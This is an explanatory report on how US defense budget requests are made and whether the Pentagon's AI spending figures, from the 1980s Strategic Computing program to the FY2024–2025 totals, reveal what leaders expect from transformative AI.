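# US Defense AI Budget Requests as Evidence of Expectations About Transformative AI

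## How a US defense budget request is made and what it contains

Each year the president asks Congress for the money to run the US armed forces. The request provides no money until Congress passes laws, but it is the most detailed public account of what the Department of Defense wants to buy. (The administration has also called it the Department of War since September 2025; "the Pentagon" here means the department under either name.) Some readers take the size and breakdown of its AI requests as a sign of how much change Pentagon leaders expect AI to bring. Whether the figures support that reading depends partly on the Pentagon's slow process for producing them and partly on how the published documents sort the money, which is mostly not by technology.

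Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary and an official who uses the term may mean something narrower. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but no longer is. None of these terms is a standard budget category, so readers have to infer expectations about transformative AI from money for things like drones, software and computing.

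### One dollar, from planning to payment

The government's fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and takes its number from the year in which it ends, so FY2024 began in October 2023. The Pentagon typically starts its internal budget process more than two years before the year in which it expects to spend the money, according to the *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing paper from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

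The first stage is planning, in which the secretary of defense issues the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that sets priorities and the resources likely to be available. It is due each February, which for the FY2024 budget meant February 2022. The services don't necessarily wait for it. According to the *Final Report* (2024) of the Commission on PPBE Reform, a panel Congress created to examine the process, the Army may start as early as the previous late summer or early fall. An Army office could therefore have included FY2024 funding for AI research in a draft in autumn 2021.

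Each service then prepares a five-year funding plan, which the Pentagon's cost assessment office reviews. Around late summer (2022 for the request discussed here), the service turns the first year of that plan into a budget estimate. The comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, checks the prices and whether the service could spend the money within the year. This last stage often gets two to four weeks, but the Commission on PPBE Reform heard that six to eight would be best. The Pentagon normally sends the result to the White House Office of Management and Budget in December, and the president usually sends the whole federal budget to Congress in February.

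The FY2024 request was a little late. President Biden submitted the federal budget on 9 March 2023, according to *FY2024 Defense Budget Request* (Keys and McGarry 2023), and the Pentagon released its detailed request on 13 March, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4. ChatGPT had come out on 30 November 2022. On the usual calendar, the services' estimates were some months old by then, and the Pentagon was weeks away from handing its budget to the White House. So very little in the FY2024 request can be a considered response to ChatGPT, and nothing in it can be a response to the public release of GPT-4. The request is better read as a baseline of what the Pentagon wanted from AI before most people had used a chatbot.

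The Pentagon issued planning guidance for the FY2025 request in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and the services may already have started some of their preparatory work by then. On the usual calendar, FY2026 is the first year for which the whole budget cycle fell after the release.

The lag alone would not have stopped leaders from requesting a sudden and very large shift toward AI, had they wanted one. Officials told the Commission on PPBE Reform that changes are possible even late in the process if senior leaders think them important enough and all parties agree. For example, the Trump administration inherited a nearly finished FY2026 budget when it took office in January 2025. By June, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025), a "relook" had found about $30 billion in cuts and savings, which the department moved to its own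 priorities. That is roughly 3.5 percent of the yearly budget, and many times any AI total the Pentagon had published by then.

After receiving the request, Congress must pass both an authorization act, which sets policy and recommends funding levels, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. For FY2024, the president signed the authorization act in December 2023 and the defense appropriations act in March 2024, nearly six months into the fiscal year. Congress usually covers such gaps with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps the government running but generally bars the Pentagon from starting new programs. In FY2025 the stopgap lasted all year, for the first time in the military's history, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The restriction on new programs most affects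 young fields such as AI, because a new program, unlike an established tank program, has no funding from the previous year to continue.

Once Congress has appropriated the money, the Pentagon can obligate it, which means signing a contract or placing an order that legally binds it to pay. It generally has to obligate money for running costs within the fiscal year, but has two years for research money and three for most procurement money. It then pays as the contractor does the work and sends in bills, which can take years more. The FY2024 research dollar could thus begin in a draft in autumn 2021, go into a contract as late as September 2025 and reach a company after that. The Commission estimates that the whole process, from a service's first proposal to the execution of a contract, often takes two years and sometimes four or more. It also notes that people in the field struggle to predict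 what technology will be available in three to six months, let alone two to four years.

Pentagon staff work on several budget cycles at once. In the Commission's illustration, they are planning for FY2028, drafting the five-year plan that starts in FY2027, finishing the FY2026 estimates, defending the FY2025 request in Congress and spending FY2024 money. An official who talks about AI may therefore be describing a budget that the public will not see for a year or two.

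### Accounts, budget lines and books

The Pentagon divides its request first by account, or type of spending. In the FY2024 request, according to Keys and McGarry's figures, operation and maintenance (O&M) made up 39.2 percent of the annual funding. It pays for running costs such as fuel, repairs and many software subscriptions. Military personnel made up 21.2 percent, and procurement, which buys finished equipment, made up 20.2 percent. Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E), which pays for developing new systems, made up about 17 percent. Most of the rest was for construction and family housing.

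AI spending can appear in any of the three largest accounts other than personnel. Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) funds laboratory projects, procurement funds finished drones, and operation and maintenance (O&M) often funds licenses for commercial chatbots.

Accounts contain budget lines, each with a number and a title. In research accounts, a line is called a program element. The Commission on PPBE Reform gives the example of 0207133F, the program element for F-16 squadrons, in which the final F stands for the Air Force. The Pentagon also uses this number in its internal plans, where it covers the squadrons' people, support equipment, maintenance and security. If the Air Force adopted a machine-learning tool to predict when F-16 parts will fail, the cost could be included in that element, and the title would not identify it as AI spending.

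The published budget consists of many documents. The Department of War's *Defense Budget Materials* page for FY2024 lists an overview, separate books of line totals for each account (the R-1 for research, the P-1 for procurement, the O-1 for O&M), and links to the services' own justification books, which run to thousands of pages and explain to Congress what each line is for. The justification books contain most of the useful detail about AI, but the detail is uneven. For research, they describe individual projects within a program element. For O&M, the lowest level is a broad group of activities such as "base operations support". A reader can often find a paragraph on what an AI research project is meant to do, but may find no mention of a chatbot subscription that thousands of staff use every day.

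The Commission heard a complaint that budgets are hard to connect to strategy because they reach Congress arranged by account and organization, not by capability. AI is a capability, so a total for it, such as the $1.8 billion the Pentagon gave for FY2024, depends on which budget lines, or parts of lines, someone chose to count.

The last piece is the five-year plan, formally the Future Years Defense Program, which projects funding, staffing and forces for the request year and at least the four years after it. The plan as a whole is classified, although the law also requires an unclassified version. Congress appropriates money based on the request year, and the Pentagon redoes the later years in every cycle. The later years are closer to a statement of intent than to a commitment, so they may be evidence of what the Pentagon expects, but it faces little consequence if they prove wrong.

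### Yearly money and one-time money

Congress provides discretionary defense funding through yearly appropriations acts and mandatory defense funding through other laws. Until recently, the distinction hardly mattered for weapons or technology. The FY2024 request included $21.5 billion in mandatory funding for the Pentagon, most of it set aside for future benefits to military retirees with disabilities.

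In FY2026 the administration began to use mandatory money for ships, missiles and research. It did so through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Both chambers must first agree on a budget resolution, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The party in power can then pass the bill without votes from the other party, but only if enough of its own members support it.

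The table lists the two types separately and leaves out ordinary mandatory funding such as retirees' benefits. The FY2024 figure comes from Keys and McGarry, the FY2025 and FY2026 figures from the Department of Defense, and the FY2027 figures from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) and Air & Space Forces Magazine.

| Fiscal year | Discretionary request ($ billion) | Mandatory request, through reconciliation ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
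|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 842.0 | 0 | 842.0 |
| 2025 | 849.8 | 0 | 849.8 |
| 2026 | 848.3 | 113.3 | 961.6 |
| 2027 | about 1,100 | 350.0 | about 1,450 |

These Pentagon totals are not adjusted for inflation. Politicians often quote a larger figure for "national defense", which adds nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy and some smaller items. For FY2026, the Pentagon request was $961.6 billion and the larger figure was quoted as "$1 trillion". For FY2027, the two figures were $1.45 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

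From FY2024 to FY2026 the yearly request rose by less than 1 percent, which is a cut after inflation. All the visible growth in FY2026 was one-time money from reconciliation. Such money can make trends misleading, as the request for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) shows. That request was $145.0 billion in FY2024. For FY2026 the Pentagon sought $142 billion in yearly money, and *Pentagon Budget 2026*, Cushman's article for the defense publisher Janes, reports that reconciliation would lift the total to $179.1 billion. The research request therefore grew by nearly a quarter with reconciliation included, but shrank slightly without it.

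The FY2026 column is only loosely a "request", because it includes money the Pentagon assumed it would get from a bill that was already before Congress when it published its overview in June 2025. The bill became law on 4 July with $156.2 billion for defense, which the Pentagon has five years to use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. The mandatory part of the FY2027 request, by contrast, depended on a bill that did not yet exist.

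One-time money is weaker evidence of a lasting change of mind than recurring money, because a leader who expects AI to matter more every year would presumably want funding that recurs. But a leader with that expectation may also take whatever money is politically available and hope to make it permanent later, so a request for one-time money does not rule the expectation out. When the request came out, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the White House projected total defense spending would fall after FY2027, possibly to $1.28 trillion.

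The size of the FY2027 request also makes increases in AI funding harder to interpret. The request was about 50 percent larger than the previous year's. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) puts RDT&E and procurement together at $756.8 billion, or 52.2 percent of the total. Their share was about 37 percent in the FY2024 request. In such a year, funding for almost any technology program can double without growing much faster than funding for ships and missiles. An increase in AI funding is more significant when it exceeds the growth in the surrounding accounts.

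### Secret money

Some of the spending most relevant to advanced AI may be secret. The United States has two intelligence budgets. The National Intelligence Program pays for all of the Central Intelligence Agency and for the strategic work of agencies such as the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the law requires the government to publish one overall figure for the national program, and the secretary of defense releases the military figure though no statute requires it.

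For FY2024, the government requested $72.4 billion for the National Intelligence Program and $29.3 billion for the Military Intelligence Program. Congress provided $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion, respectively, according to *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a table from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Much of this money is included in the Pentagon totals above, so adding the two sets of figures would count it twice.

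ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives a request of $81.9 billion for the national program, the same as the year before. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives $50.0 billion for the military program. Congress had appropriated $30.9 billion for that program in FY2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026), so the department was requesting an increase of more than 60 percent. AI might account for a good part of the increase, but so might satellites or a decision to move existing work from one heading to another. The department has ruled out releasing further detail, so outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is right.

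The ordinary defense budget also funds classified work. The public budget books contain lines titled "Classified Programs" that give a dollar amount but no description. A reader can learn from these lines which service is asking for the money, which account it would come from, and whether the amount is growing, but not what it is for. Summaries include classified work in larger totals. For example, the Department of War's FY2027 figure of over $75 billion for space covers "classified programs" along with launches, GPS and missile warning.

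The $1.8 billion AI total for FY2024 equals less than 2 percent of that year's two intelligence requests. A classified AI effort several times as large could fit inside those requests without being visible, so a small public figure cannot establish that the government was doing little on AI. The possibility of a hidden effort is not evidence that one existed. Members of the House and Senate intelligence committees are better placed to judge, since they receive classified justification books for the National Intelligence Program.

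## When spending reveals what an organization expects

A large AI request is evidence of what Pentagon leaders believe only if four conditions hold, each of which can fail on its own. The leaders must have some expectation about AI, that expectation must make them see more value in spending now, they must be able to move the money, and the published figures must show the move.

### Four premises and what can go wrong with them

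Many offices shape a budget request before it reaches Congress, and the people in them may disagree about AI. Some may never have thought about transformative AI at all. A drone office might be full of people who expect it while the comptroller's staff consider it a fad, and the figure sent to Congress would be a compromise between them. It is usually safer to treat a budget line as evidence about the people who fought for it than about the Pentagon as a whole.

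A secretary of defense who is sure that AI will remake war by the mid-2030s may still not want to spend much on it today, because private firms may already be paying to develop it. If several companies are going to build the models anyway, the Pentagon can wait and buy access, and a dollar will probably buy more computing power in three years. These are strong reasons to delay spending on general-purpose model research, but much weaker ones for delaying things that no company will supply without being asked, such as data centers fit for classified work, tests of models on military tasks, and staff who know how to use them. Those take years to put in place, so a leader who expected transformative AI would have reason to start on them early even if private labs built every frontier model.

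Leaders may also want to move money but be unable to. Budgets change slowly, members of Congress defend programs that employ their voters, and spending caps limit the total (one held the FY2025 request flat). These constraints are a good explanation for why the Pentagon did not rebuild itself around AI, but a weaker one for why a particular AI line stayed small. The $1.8 billion that the Pentagon counted as AI in FY2024 was about 0.2 percent of its request, so tripling it would have taken about another 0.4 percent. Determined leaders could probably have found that much under any cap. In 2025, Pentagon leaders moved about $30 billion in a few months.

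Labeling also distorts the AI budget total. When AI is popular, an office has a reason to relabel an old data project as AI, which raises the total without any new work. AI work funded under other lines, such as the one for F-16 squadrons, makes the total too small. There is no reason to think these errors cancel out. A change in a single line whose contents stay the same is therefore better evidence than a change in a newly compiled headline total.

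### How far a budget should move a reader

Even if all four premises hold, leaders might have requested the same money without expecting transformative AI. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the budget request is if leaders expect transformative AI than if they don't. For example, a homeowner who buys flood insurance may expect a flood, but if the bank requires every borrower to buy it, the purchase is not evidence of what the homeowner expects, because it would have happened either way.

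The rule for using the ratio is short:

odds after seeing the budget = odds before × (probability of the budget if leaders expect transformative AI ÷ probability of the budget if they do not)

In a hypothetical example, a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Pentagon leaders expect transformative AI, and then sees a large AI budget request. The reader judges that such a request was 60 percent likely if the leaders expect transformative AI and 40 percent likely if they don't, perhaps because drones are popular in Congress and money is plentiful. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the first case and 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.28 for the second, so the reader's new estimate is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.28), or about 39 percent. If ordinary motives had only a 10 percent chance of producing the request, the estimate would be 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.07), or 72 percent.

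| What the reader sees | Likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4 | Likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The request appears | 39% | 72% |
| The request does not appear | 22% | 16% |

Both columns use the same 0.6. The answers differ because the request could more easily have come about for other reasons in one column than in the other, so reading a budget is mostly a matter of looking for those reasons. The bottom row shows that a missing request is also evidence, though in this example it changes the estimate less than the striking request does.

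Budget lines count as separate evidence only if they have separate causes. Two lines with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise a reader's probability from 30 percent to about 49 percent if each had its own causes. If one windfall paid for both, the second line adds very little evidence. This matters for FY2026 and FY2027, when a great deal of new money was to come through reconciliation.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since there is only one Pentagon and it has not faced this choice before. The arithmetic is still useful because it requires a reader who calls a request "proof that they see it coming" to estimate how likely the same request would have been if the Pentagon did not expect transformative AI.

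### Three expectations and the budgets to look for

Three specific expectations about AI would lead to different budgets. The first is that AI is a useful tool for office work and analysis, like a better search engine or spreadsheet. The second is that AI matters chiefly for guiding cheap drones, which can then find their targets when an enemy jams their radio links. The third and most ambitious is that general AI will transform war and the economy within about ten years. Whether leaders expect AI to matter at all is too vague a question to test, because almost everyone would now say yes.

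| Item | Useful office tool | Guidance for cheap drones | General AI within about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Rented commercial cloud, growing with the number of users | Small chips aboard the drones, and modest computing to train their software | Very large data centers, owned or reserved years ahead, some for secret work |
| Model access | Cheap licenses that are easy to switch | Small specialized models, with little need for frontier ones | Assured access to the best models from several developers, including on secret networks |
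| Security of models | Ordinary data protection | Protection against jamming and against the capture of a drone's software | Heavy spending to stop rivals stealing frontier models, including help for private developers |
| Evaluation | Checks on accuracy and privacy | Field trials and counts of targeting errors | A standing staff that tests each new frontier model for dangerous abilities and for obedience to its operators |
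| Staff | Short courses for many people | Drone operators, software engineers and repair crews | Specialists in frontier AI, and planners who work out how the forces should change |
| Slow weapons programs | No cuts | Cuts to some crewed aircraft and vehicles | Cuts or delays to weapons due after the mid-2030s, unless AI makes them more useful |

Some budget items distinguish between the three expectations better than others. Drone funding helps separate the expectation that AI will mainly be used in drones from the expectation that it will mainly be used for office work, but someone who expected general AI would probably want drones too. Chatbot licenses are consistent with all three expectations. Spending on computing power falls in between, because enough office users could also justify a large data center. What it suggests depends on the data center's size and purpose.

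Spending on model security and evaluation is better evidence of what leaders expect. A frontier model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A leader who expected those weights to decide the balance of power would have an excellent reason to pay for guarding another company's weights against foreign spies, while one who thought of models as office software would have little reason to do so. The sums are also small enough that spending caps would hardly constrain them.

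Cuts to slow weapons programs would be the hardest signal to fake. A leader who expects war to change completely within ten years has little obvious reason to keep paying, on the old schedule, for a bomber or submarine that arrives in fifteen. But the programs might continue anyway, either because Congress refuses the cuts or because the leader thinks an AI system will need ships and aircraft to command, which would make the programs more valuable. Making the cuts would therefore be stronger evidence that a leader expects such a change than keeping the programs would be evidence against it.

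A leader can also hold more than one of these views, with different degrees of confidence. Someone who sees a 15 percent chance of general AI within ten years might sensibly spend billions as a hedge because the stakes are so high, while someone who sees a 60 percent chance might spend the same amount because Congress will allow no more. Spending depends on the stakes and the alternatives as well as the probability, so even a revealing budget gives only a rough idea of how likely its backers thought the outcome was.

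### How budgets normally move

Judging whether a request would have appeared anyway requires some idea of how budgets usually behave. For a long time the standard account was incrementalism, which the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964). *Aaron Wildavsky, Incrementalism, and Defense Budgeting* (Jones and McCaffery, 1994) traces the idea through his work. Because nobody could calculate each year what the government ought to spend on everything, officials take last year's sum, the "base", more or less for granted and argue about the increase, of which each agency expects its fair share. Incrementalism also has practical advantages, since a small mistake is easier to reverse than a large one and people can plan around a budget that stays roughly where it was.

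If incrementalism fully explained budgets, they would be nearly useless as evidence of expectations, because an AI budget line would grow by a few percent whether its managers expected transformative AI or only minor improvements in software.

It isn't the whole truth. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, put the idea into a form that they could test. In its simplest version this year's budget is last year's plus a random adjustment:

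P(t) = P(t−1) + e(t)

Here P(t) is the budget in year t and e(t) is the net effect of many small pressures. Budget changes produced this way, collected over many programs and years, should form a bell curve. Economic growth would shift the curve to the right without changing its shape. Jones and Baumgartner collected the yearly inflation-adjusted percentage changes in categories of the US budget from FY1947 to FY2003.

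Compared with a bell curve, the distribution of budget changes had a taller, narrower peak of tiny changes and longer tails of very large ones, a shape statisticians call leptokurtic. Other researchers have found the same shape in British, German and Danish budgets and in those of American cities.

Jones and Baumgartner attribute the shape to limited attention. Governments rarely lack information, since interest groups, agencies and think tanks supply it free, but senior people can attend to only a few matters at a time. A documented problem can be ignored for years and then dominate the agenda within a week. In their example, policymakers had plenty of warnings that prisoners were being abused at Abu Ghraib in Iraq but treated them as irrelevant until photographs came out.

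A flat AI budget is weak evidence that nobody expects much from AI, because most budget lines are flat most of the time. A sudden jump is stronger evidence that something has changed, but the change may be in attention rather than in beliefs about the long run. Film of cheap drones destroying tanks could cause such a jump. The largest swings in defense spending since 1950 have tended to come with wars or new presidents, including Truman's buildup for Korea, Kennedy's spending on civil defense and the cuts under George H. W. Bush after the Cold War. A new president took office in January 2025, so a jump in the FY2026 request has an obvious explanation other than changed expectations about AI.

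Wildavsky thought that defense differed from other budgets because foreign governments, as Jones and McCaffery report, watch the totals and react to them. Leaders may therefore choose a large round number partly for its effect on a rival. Wildavsky also held that the Pentagon does not really follow its planning system, and that it spreads programs over many congressional districts to protect them. If so, budget lines depend less on strategists' forecasts than the official diagrams suggest.

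Grand language about a budget also doesn't guarantee that the budget is unusual. *Modest and balanced* (Sharp, 2026) compared President Trump's first-term defense buildup, from 2017 to 2020, with earlier buildups and found modest increases in readiness, forces and weapons, not the colossal rebuilding that people claimed at the time.

### Reading AI expectations from interest rates

Economists have tried to make a similar inference from interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they expected it to enrich everyone or to kill everyone.

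In the good case, people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) gives the intuition that an extra dollar is worth less to people once they are richer, so lenders require a higher interest rate. In the bad case, people doubt they will live to enjoy their savings, so they also want to spend now.

A textbook formula gives a sense of the size:

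r = ρ + θg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's ordinary impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how strongly people prefer a steady standard of living to a rising one. The last term, h, is the yearly chance of extinction. For illustration, if ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, the rate is 3 percent with 2 percent growth and no extinction risk. If people expect 20 percent growth instead, the rate is 21 percent. If they expect 2 percent growth and a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction, it is 8 percent.

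In the online post that came before the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or the markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses the same reasoning and adds share prices. If investors saw AGI coming, rates should be high, shares in companies that AGI could replace should be cheap, and shares in companies that own or supply it should be expensive. The table of budgets above follows the same method of working out what each belief would lead people to do and then looking for that pattern.

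Critics have questioned whether people who expect transformative AI would borrow more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so expecting fast growth may not translate simply into a wish to borrow. Others doubt that people who feared extinction would borrow heavily, since they would have to repay the loans if they were wrong. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) extends the theory by considering competition for wealth. If wealth held when AI arrives determines who gets the gains, households will compete for it beforehand, which also changes interest rates. In the model's baseline cases, one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition.

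Interest rates have one large advantage over budgets as evidence. An investor who thinks the market underrates AI can profit by betting against it if right, and such bets push the price toward the better-informed view. A Pentagon analyst who thinks the department underrates AI can argue for a change but can't profit from correcting the budget, so a mistaken budget can last much longer. Budgets are more detailed, however. An interest rate is a single number that reflects inflation, government debt and many other things besides AI, whereas a budget at least shows whether the money is for data centers or drones.

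### A test case: Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The Pentagon has announced a leap in machine intelligence before, and historians have since examined its spending. In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, published a plan for computers that could see, understand speech, plan and reason. *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised to demonstrate them in three applications: a vehicle that drove itself, an assistant for combat pilots, and a system to help manage battles for an aircraft carrier group. DARPA wrote that the technology "could fundamentally change the nature of future conflicts". It put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, with $50 million, $95 million and $150 million for the first three years and amounts for the next two that would depend on progress.

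A reader in 1984 had good reason to think that somebody at DARPA expected a transformation, because the language was explicit and the funding was due to triple in two years. But the first year's $50 million was only about 0.02 percent of the roughly $258 billion defense budget proposed for the year before, so it provided almost no evidence about what the Pentagon as a whole expected.

Even within DARPA, leaders disagreed about what they wanted. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a split between Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office and conceived the program, and Robert Cooper, the agency's director. Kahn believed that AI was within reach and wanted to strengthen all of computer research, while Cooper wanted applications he could show to the military and Congress. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*,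 Cooper was the better salesman because he was willing to name specific uses in advance, which Kahn thought was somewhat futile. The planned budget was closer to Kahn's priorities than to the sales pitch. Military applications were to get $6 million of the first $50 million and $27 million of the $150 million in the third year, although their funding was planned to grow quickly after that.

Congress was worried about Japan, which had announced its own large program, the Fifth Generation. A senior House staff member urged Cooper to ask for substantially more than $50 million. Cooper and Kahn had been to Japan and thought the Japanese were well behind, but Cooper still used Japan to argue for the money, as he later cheerfully admitted. So Congress provided part of the money out of a fear that the people requesting it did not share. An outsider would have been wrong to infer from the budget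 that DARPA was alarmed about Japan.

The amounts soon parted from the plan.

| Fiscal year | Planned in 1983 ($ million) | What happened, from Roland and Shiman ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68.2 spent |
| 1986 | 150 | 142 requested, about 104 available |
| 1987 | Left open | 102.3 allocated |
| 1988 | Left open | 132 allocated, the highest of any year |

The program's first five years came to about $457 million, roughly a quarter less than planned, assuming DARPA spent all of the $50 million planned for 1984. Most of the shortfall had little to do with opinions of AI. In 1985 the main cause was the transfer of research on gallium arsenide chips, a fast alternative to silicon, to President Reagan's missile defense program. In December 1985, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act imposed automatic cuts to reduce the deficit. Reagan exempted missile defense and military pay, so the rest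 of the Pentagon took larger cuts. Congress also set aside $12 million of the program's money for a computing center at Syracuse University. Lost enthusiasm played some part, because James Tegnalia, DARPA's acting director in late 1985, cared more for weapons than for computers and held back some of the funds.

The clearest change in expectations appears in the breakdown by project and hardly shows in the totals. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, thought that existing AI methods had no future and compared the pursuit of machine intelligence to rowing to the moon. Between 1987 and 1989, DARPA's money for AI and robotics, including some from outside the Strategic Computing program, fell from $47 million to less than $31 million. Yet funding for Strategic Computing as a whole peaked in 1988. A reader who followed only the total would have inferred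 growing confidence in AI just as the office's director was losing patience with it.

Schwartz, who controlled the budget, also doubted how much government money could do. An IBM official had told him that the company spent $1 billion a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframe computers, which is about what Strategic Computing cost in a decade. Schwartz thought the government's programs were "a drop in the bucket" by comparison. This repeats the earlier objection about private firms.

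Even the decade's total was hard to establish. DARPA had commissioned the history and then withdrew its support, and Roland and Shiman never got full access to the files or found an official account of what the program cost. Roland filed a freedom of information request and received lists that added up to just over $1 billion, but it was unclear whether this was money committed or money paid. Secret funds had also moved in and out of the program, and a former DARPA manager could only estimate that the amounts were about equal.

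The Strategic Computing program did not produce the promised machine intelligence, although it did produce useful work on speech recognition, military planning software and parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors. The expectation behind the 1983 plan seems to have been sincere, at least on Kahn's part, but the timing was wrong. By 1990 DARPA had turned toward high-performance computing for scientific calculation. The Strategic Computing budget category lasted until 1993, so anyone who counted it as AI spending in those last years was counting a program that had largely given up on its original goal.

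## The AI totals requested for fiscal 2024 and 2025

In March 2023 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI and machine learning in FY2024. A year later it asked for $1.8 billion again for FY2025. The FY2024 budget documents, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon requesting more than $3B for AI, JADC2*, said the money would help the department put "responsible AI/ML-enabled capabilities" into use on secure platforms, train its workforce, and manage and modernize its data. According to DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025*, the FY2025 overview book described its $1.8 billion in the same words.

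The description would fit almost any large organization preparing to use AI. Training staff and cleaning up data make sense whether leaders expect a better office tool, smarter drones or general AI within ten years, so the description gives little indication of which they expect. It also omits frontier models and the security and testing they would need.

The AI total was also small, at 0.21 percent of the Department of Defense's $842.0 billion request for FY2024. The department requested $5.3 billion that year for the B-21 bomber alone. The AI total was equal to about 1.2 percent of the $145.0 billion RDT&E request, though some of the AI money was probably in other accounts. The FY2025 percentages are almost identical.

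It is also unclear what counts as AI spending. The Pentagon's FY2024 request gave a separate total of $1.4 billion for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), an effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. Government auditors have described JADC2 as dependent on AI, but it isn't clear whether any program appears in both totals.

### Earlier totals and the apparent doubling

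The Pentagon requested $874 million for AI in FY2022, so the total seems to have doubled in two years. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon to spend $874 million on artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* (2021) reported that the money would support more than 600 AI efforts, about 50 percent more than the year before. The Pentagon's entire FY2022 request was $715 billion, with $112 billion for RDT&E, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Fears of Pentagon budget cuts next year are unfounded*.

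The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI* cites a different count from the Congressional Research Service, which put the Pentagon's unclassified AI investment at a proposed $2.5 billion for fiscal 2021, up from $600 million five years earlier.

| Fiscal year | AI total requested | Share of the whole request |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.5 billion (Congressional Research Service count) | 0.35% |
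| 2022 | $874 million | 0.12% |
| 2023 | No comparable total | – |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | 0.21% |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | 0.21% |

The fall of about two-thirds in AI funding that the table shows for FY2022 does not seem to have happened. FedScoop described that year's $874 million as a "slight boost" on the previous year, so the Pentagon's own figure for FY2021 must have been well under $1 billion. Two counts of the department's AI spending for FY2021 therefore differed by a factor of nearly three because they used different definitions, and that difference is larger than the doubling the table shows after FY2022.

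The project counts don't agree either. The Congressional Research Service reported about 600 AI projects under way when it wrote about FY2021. If the Pentagon's "more than 600" for FY2022 really was a 50 percent increase, the earlier number should have been nearer 400. If the number of projects grew by half while the money grew only slightly, either the average project shrank a lot or, more plausibly, officials got better at finding existing projects.

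The Pentagon does not seem to have published a comparable total for FY2023. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s largest ever RDT&E budget request reflects AI prioritization* (2022) tied AI to the $130.1 billion request for all research and development. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used the same figure to illustrate the growing investment in AI. Most of that money was for aircraft, missiles, satellites and other non-AI items, so the figure can't be used as the FY2023 AI total.

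Some of the rise from FY2022 to FY2024 reflects general growth in research budgets. If AI had only kept pace with RDT&E, the $874 million would have grown to about $1.13 billion. The remaining $670 million or so must come from a mix of new AI work and a broader count of what qualifies as AI.

One reason to suspect a wider count is that the office responsible for AI changed in between. In 2022 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon created to spread data and AI tools, replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. *Budget Trends and the Future of AI in U.S. Defense* (2025), by the market research firm Forecast International, shows appropriations rising from $10.3 million in FY2022 to $320.4 million in FY2023 during the change. The firm suggests that consolidation may have improved how money was allocated. A simpler explanation is that existing work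 moved under the new office's name, since offices very rarely expand their activity thirtyfold in a year. The official description of the $1.8 billion also includes "DOD-wide data management", so the total could grow a great deal without any new AI projects.

### How the Pentagon counts AI

When DefenseScoop asked in March 2024 what the $1.8 billion covered, officials could not immediately confirm or list all the programs in it. This was the second year the Pentagon had published the figure. The department's attempt to count AI a few years earlier helps explain the officials' difficulty.

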